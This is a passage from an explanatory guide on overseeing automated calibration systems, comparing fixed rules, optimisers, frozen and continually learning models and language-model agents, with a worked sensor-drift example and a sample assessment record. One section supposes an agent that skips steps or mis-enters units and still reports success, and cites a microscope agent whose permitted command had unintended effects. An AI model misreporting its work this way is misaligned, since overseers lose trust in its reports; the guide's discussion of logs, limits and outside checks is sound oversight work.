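| If conditions changed during a simulated run | Found the target again | Relied on outdated data and did much worse |

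The model's advantage shrank on the real accelerator. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this favourable to the model would still occur about a quarter of the time, so the 22 real trials alone are weak evidence that the model was better. Its typical error rose from 4 µm in simulation to about 24 µm, although part of the increase comes from the screen, which can't resolve much less than 20 µm.

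Many earlier versions did excellently in simulation but sometimes didn't work at all on the accelerator. Good results in simulation are therefore not enough to approve a frozen model, and the same goes for the Siemens controller, which also learned in simulation. The final version occasionally made the magnets swing back and forth around the target, and the team doesn't know why. However, neither method ever left the beam worse than it was at the start, and the real trials took place on nine days over an 82-day period, so conditions varied somewhat.

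Oscillation is easy to detect automatically because the settings keep moving after they should have settled. The software can stop after a fixed number of steps and restore the previous settings. Engineers should test the frozen model on the real machine across the whole range of conditions.

A model that keeps learning can adapt when the machine or its surroundings change. PlatinA's platform continuously retrains its models on new production data and stores every calibration to use in retraining. The white paper says that retraining makes the models' predictions more accurate, but gives no figures that separate its effect from that of the rest of the system.

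The system risks a feedback loop like the one in the repair agent's ranking of damp complaints. If a worn fitting makes a force sensor read slightly high, a check with the same sensor won't reveal the error, so the system stores the calibration as a success and trains on it. The error becomes visible only when settings drift in one direction over weeks, or when a new version gives different results on old test cases.

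Besides the usual version tests and rollback, the factory needs a limit on the total change in the settings since the last outside check, because a limit on each night's change wouldn't stop small changes from adding up. Ideally, the model learns only from calibrations that an outside check has confirmed.

### A language-model agent with tools

A language model can run a calibration by following written instructions and calling tools that move the machine, read a sensor or change a setting. In *Toward Full Autonomous Laboratory Instrumentation Control with Large Language Models*, Xie, He and Castellanos-Gomez (2025) used models such as ChatGPT to program laboratory equipment and then build agents that operate instruments independently. This makes automation possible for people who can't program, but the people in charge may not be able to check the code.

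Agents can make mistakes that no list of permitted commands will catch. *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy* (2026) describes an agent that runs a microscope for examining surfaces. A person first trained the agent like an apprentice, and a separate program checks each command against a list of permitted actions before passing it to the instrument. In a later run, the agent needed to shake part of the instrument and used a gradual ramp to reach the right strength. The command was apparently permitted, but the ramp made each shake last far longer than the agent had planned. The operator noticed and corrected the mistake, which nobody would have done if the agent had been running without a human in the loop.

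Human corrections help with only some kinds of error. *Operating advanced scientific instruments with AI agents that learn on the job* (2025) tested agents that store an operator's instructions and reuse them. This helped the agents call the right functions in the right order, but it didn't improve how well they interpreted images. An agent that misreads a gauge in a camera picture might therefore misread it again even after several corrections. The study adds that instruments drift and need regular calibration, and that full automation needs further safeguards.

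Giving this job to an agent is somewhat circular, because an agent that calibrates a machine depends on readings that are only as accurate as the last calibration. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that calibrated instruments, reliable scheduling and error handling supply much of the autonomy in automated laboratories, and that language models need them too.

An agent's failures are also harder to recognise, because they don't follow a pattern. It might skip a step one night, enter microns as millimetres the next, and report success both times. The log therefore has to contain every command and reading, not just the agent's summary. The factory can limit the range and duration of each command as well as its type, and leave the arithmetic to an ordinary program. Better still, it could let the agent only start a fixed calibration routine and report the result,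 without access to the corrections. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) keeps explicit controls on safety, resources and access even at the highest of its laboratory autonomy levels.

| Version | How it calibrates | Typical failure | How the failure shows | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Looks up or calculates a correction | Wrong input, or a situation the rule doesn't cover | The same error on every part | Full test before use; sensor checks; retest after changes |
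| Optimiser within limits | Tries settings and keeps the best | A setting that is unsafe under load; false readings | Settings at the edge of the range; long searches | Limits in the controller; no part in the machine; test under load |
| Frozen model | Applies what it learned in simulation | Works in simulation but not on the machine; oscillation | Settings that never settle | Tests on the real machine; a step limit; restore the old settings |
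| Model that keeps learning | Adjusts itself to new readings | Learns from its own errors | Slow creep; new answers to old cases | Tests for each version; a limit on total change; rollback |
| Language-model agent | Chooses and calls tools | Permitted commands with unintended effects | No fixed pattern; a report that doesn't match the readings | Few tools, with limits on range and duration; a complete log |

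A factory can choose the technology partly by how much of this oversight it can provide. Kaiser and colleagues recommend a trained model for tasks that come up regularly, because building one takes a lot of engineering, and an optimiser for tasks that come up only a few times. If one sensor needs one correction a night, a fixed rule is often enough, and it needs the least oversight of the five.

### A sensor that drifts while every check passes

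One failure can affect all five versions. Suppose the learning machine, which measures the thickness of metal parts, has a sensor that drifts by 1 µm a day. Every night the machine measures a part, works out its correction, measures the part again and passes its own check if the two corrected readings agree. Both come from the same sensor and are wrong by the same amount, so they always agree. Its readings may be wrong by up to 10 µm before it starts to accept bad parts. (All these figures are invented.)

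| Day | Real error | Difference between the two readings | The machine's own check | Within the 10 µm tolerance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 µm | 0 µm | Pass | Yes |
| 5 | 5 µm | 0 µm | Pass | Yes |
| 10 | 10 µm | 0 µm | Pass | Only just |
| 11 | 11 µm | 0 µm | Pass | No |

Only a reference from outside the machine can reveal this. For example, a technician could measure the same parts on a separate instrument with its own calibration. The longest safe interval between such checks is

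tolerance / (safety factor × drift per day)

With a safety factor of two, the check is due after 10 / (2 × 1), or five days. The factor leaves room for an underestimate of the drift. If the sensor drifted by 2 µm a day, the error would reach 10 µm just as the check was due.

The machine measures 200 parts a day, so up to 1,000 parts are waiting for confirmation when the technician arrives. If the factory has already shipped them, a failed check means a recall. If the readings drifted by 3 µm a day, they would go out of tolerance after three days and eight hours, and about 330 of the 1,000 parts would be in doubt. A sudden fault, such as somebody knocking the sensor just after a check, would put nearly all 1,000 parts in doubt, and the safety factor wouldn't help. A daily check would reduce the number waiting to 200, and the cost formula can show whether that is worth the technician's time.

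A steel block of known thickness would also expose the drift, even if the machine's own sensor measured the block, because the block's thickness doesn't depend on the sensor. The formula machine uses such a block, so it doesn't have this fault. A separate instrument would also reveal a chip in the block.

The version also affects the repair. A fixed rule works properly again as soon as the technician corrects the sensor. The learning machine has trained on wrong readings for five nights, so the factory has to delete those readings and restore the last model that an outside check confirmed. Otherwise the machine will keep correcting for an error that is no longer there.

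Real systems do have problems when they rely on their own sensors. *Kalibration einer hochpräzisen Messzelle auf Beckhoff SPS Basis* (Fässler, 2021), a Swiss student project, describes a measuring cell for checking the quality of plastic parts. The cell's software could calibrate it using its own measuring systems, but the results weren't representative, partly because the arm holding a sensor bent and vibrated easily. The cell still lacked a calibration artefact, an object of known dimensions like the steel block.

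The PlatinA white paper doesn't specify which instrument takes the check measurements in step 4. If the same force sensors take them, a successful check shows only that their readings are consistent. An assessor should ask which instrument is used before asking about the 70%.

### A completed assessment record

The following record for the learning machine uses invented details. Each function has its own level because the factory lets the machine correct itself but not release parts.

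| Entry | Finding |
|---|---|
| System and version | Thickness-measuring machine, software 3.2. It stores a new, numbered model every night |
| Boundary | The sensor, the model and the program that applies the correction. The separate instrument is outside |
| Operating conditions | Steel parts 5–50 mm thick, at 18–24 °C, up to 200 a day |
| Level: correcting the readings | Human out of the loop. Nobody sees a correction before it takes effect |
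| Level: releasing parts | Human in the loop. The quality technician releases each batch after the outside check |
| Capability and permission | The model could calculate any correction. The controller allows changes of 2 µm a night and 5 µm in total between outside checks |
| How it works | Learned model that keeps learning from the machine's own readings (supplier's manual, 12 October) |
| Predictability | Same input, same output within one version (own test, 200 repeats, 9 November) |
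| Explanations and confidence | None. The technician sees only the correction |
| Reversibility | Anyone on shift can restore an earlier correction in a minute (tried on 9 November). Nobody can easily recover shipped parts |
| Copies | Unknown. Assume that other customers' machines have the same faults |
| Worst likely error | Sensor drift or damage, with up to 1,000 parts in doubt |
| Safety function | No. The guards and the emergency stop work without it. Reassess under machinery law if anybody connects it to either |
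| Automatic checks | 50 stored cases every night. If the new model fails any, the previous one stays in use |
| Independent check | Every five days, ten parts on the separate instrument. The factory holds all parts until then |
| Test of the oversight | The production manager secretly shifted the readings by 6 µm three times, and the technician found it each time. Too few to rely on |
| What would lower the level | A missed outside check, a difference above 5 µm, a failed model two nights in a row, a new sensor, or parts or temperatures outside the stated range. The technician must then approve every correction |
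| Decision | Permitted until 1 June 2027, then approval for every correction unless the production manager renews it |

Both levels would stay the same if the machine used the frozen version. The factory could drop the nightly test and would have no wrong lessons to delete after a fault. It would still need the outside check every five days, because the sensor drifts at the same rate with either model.
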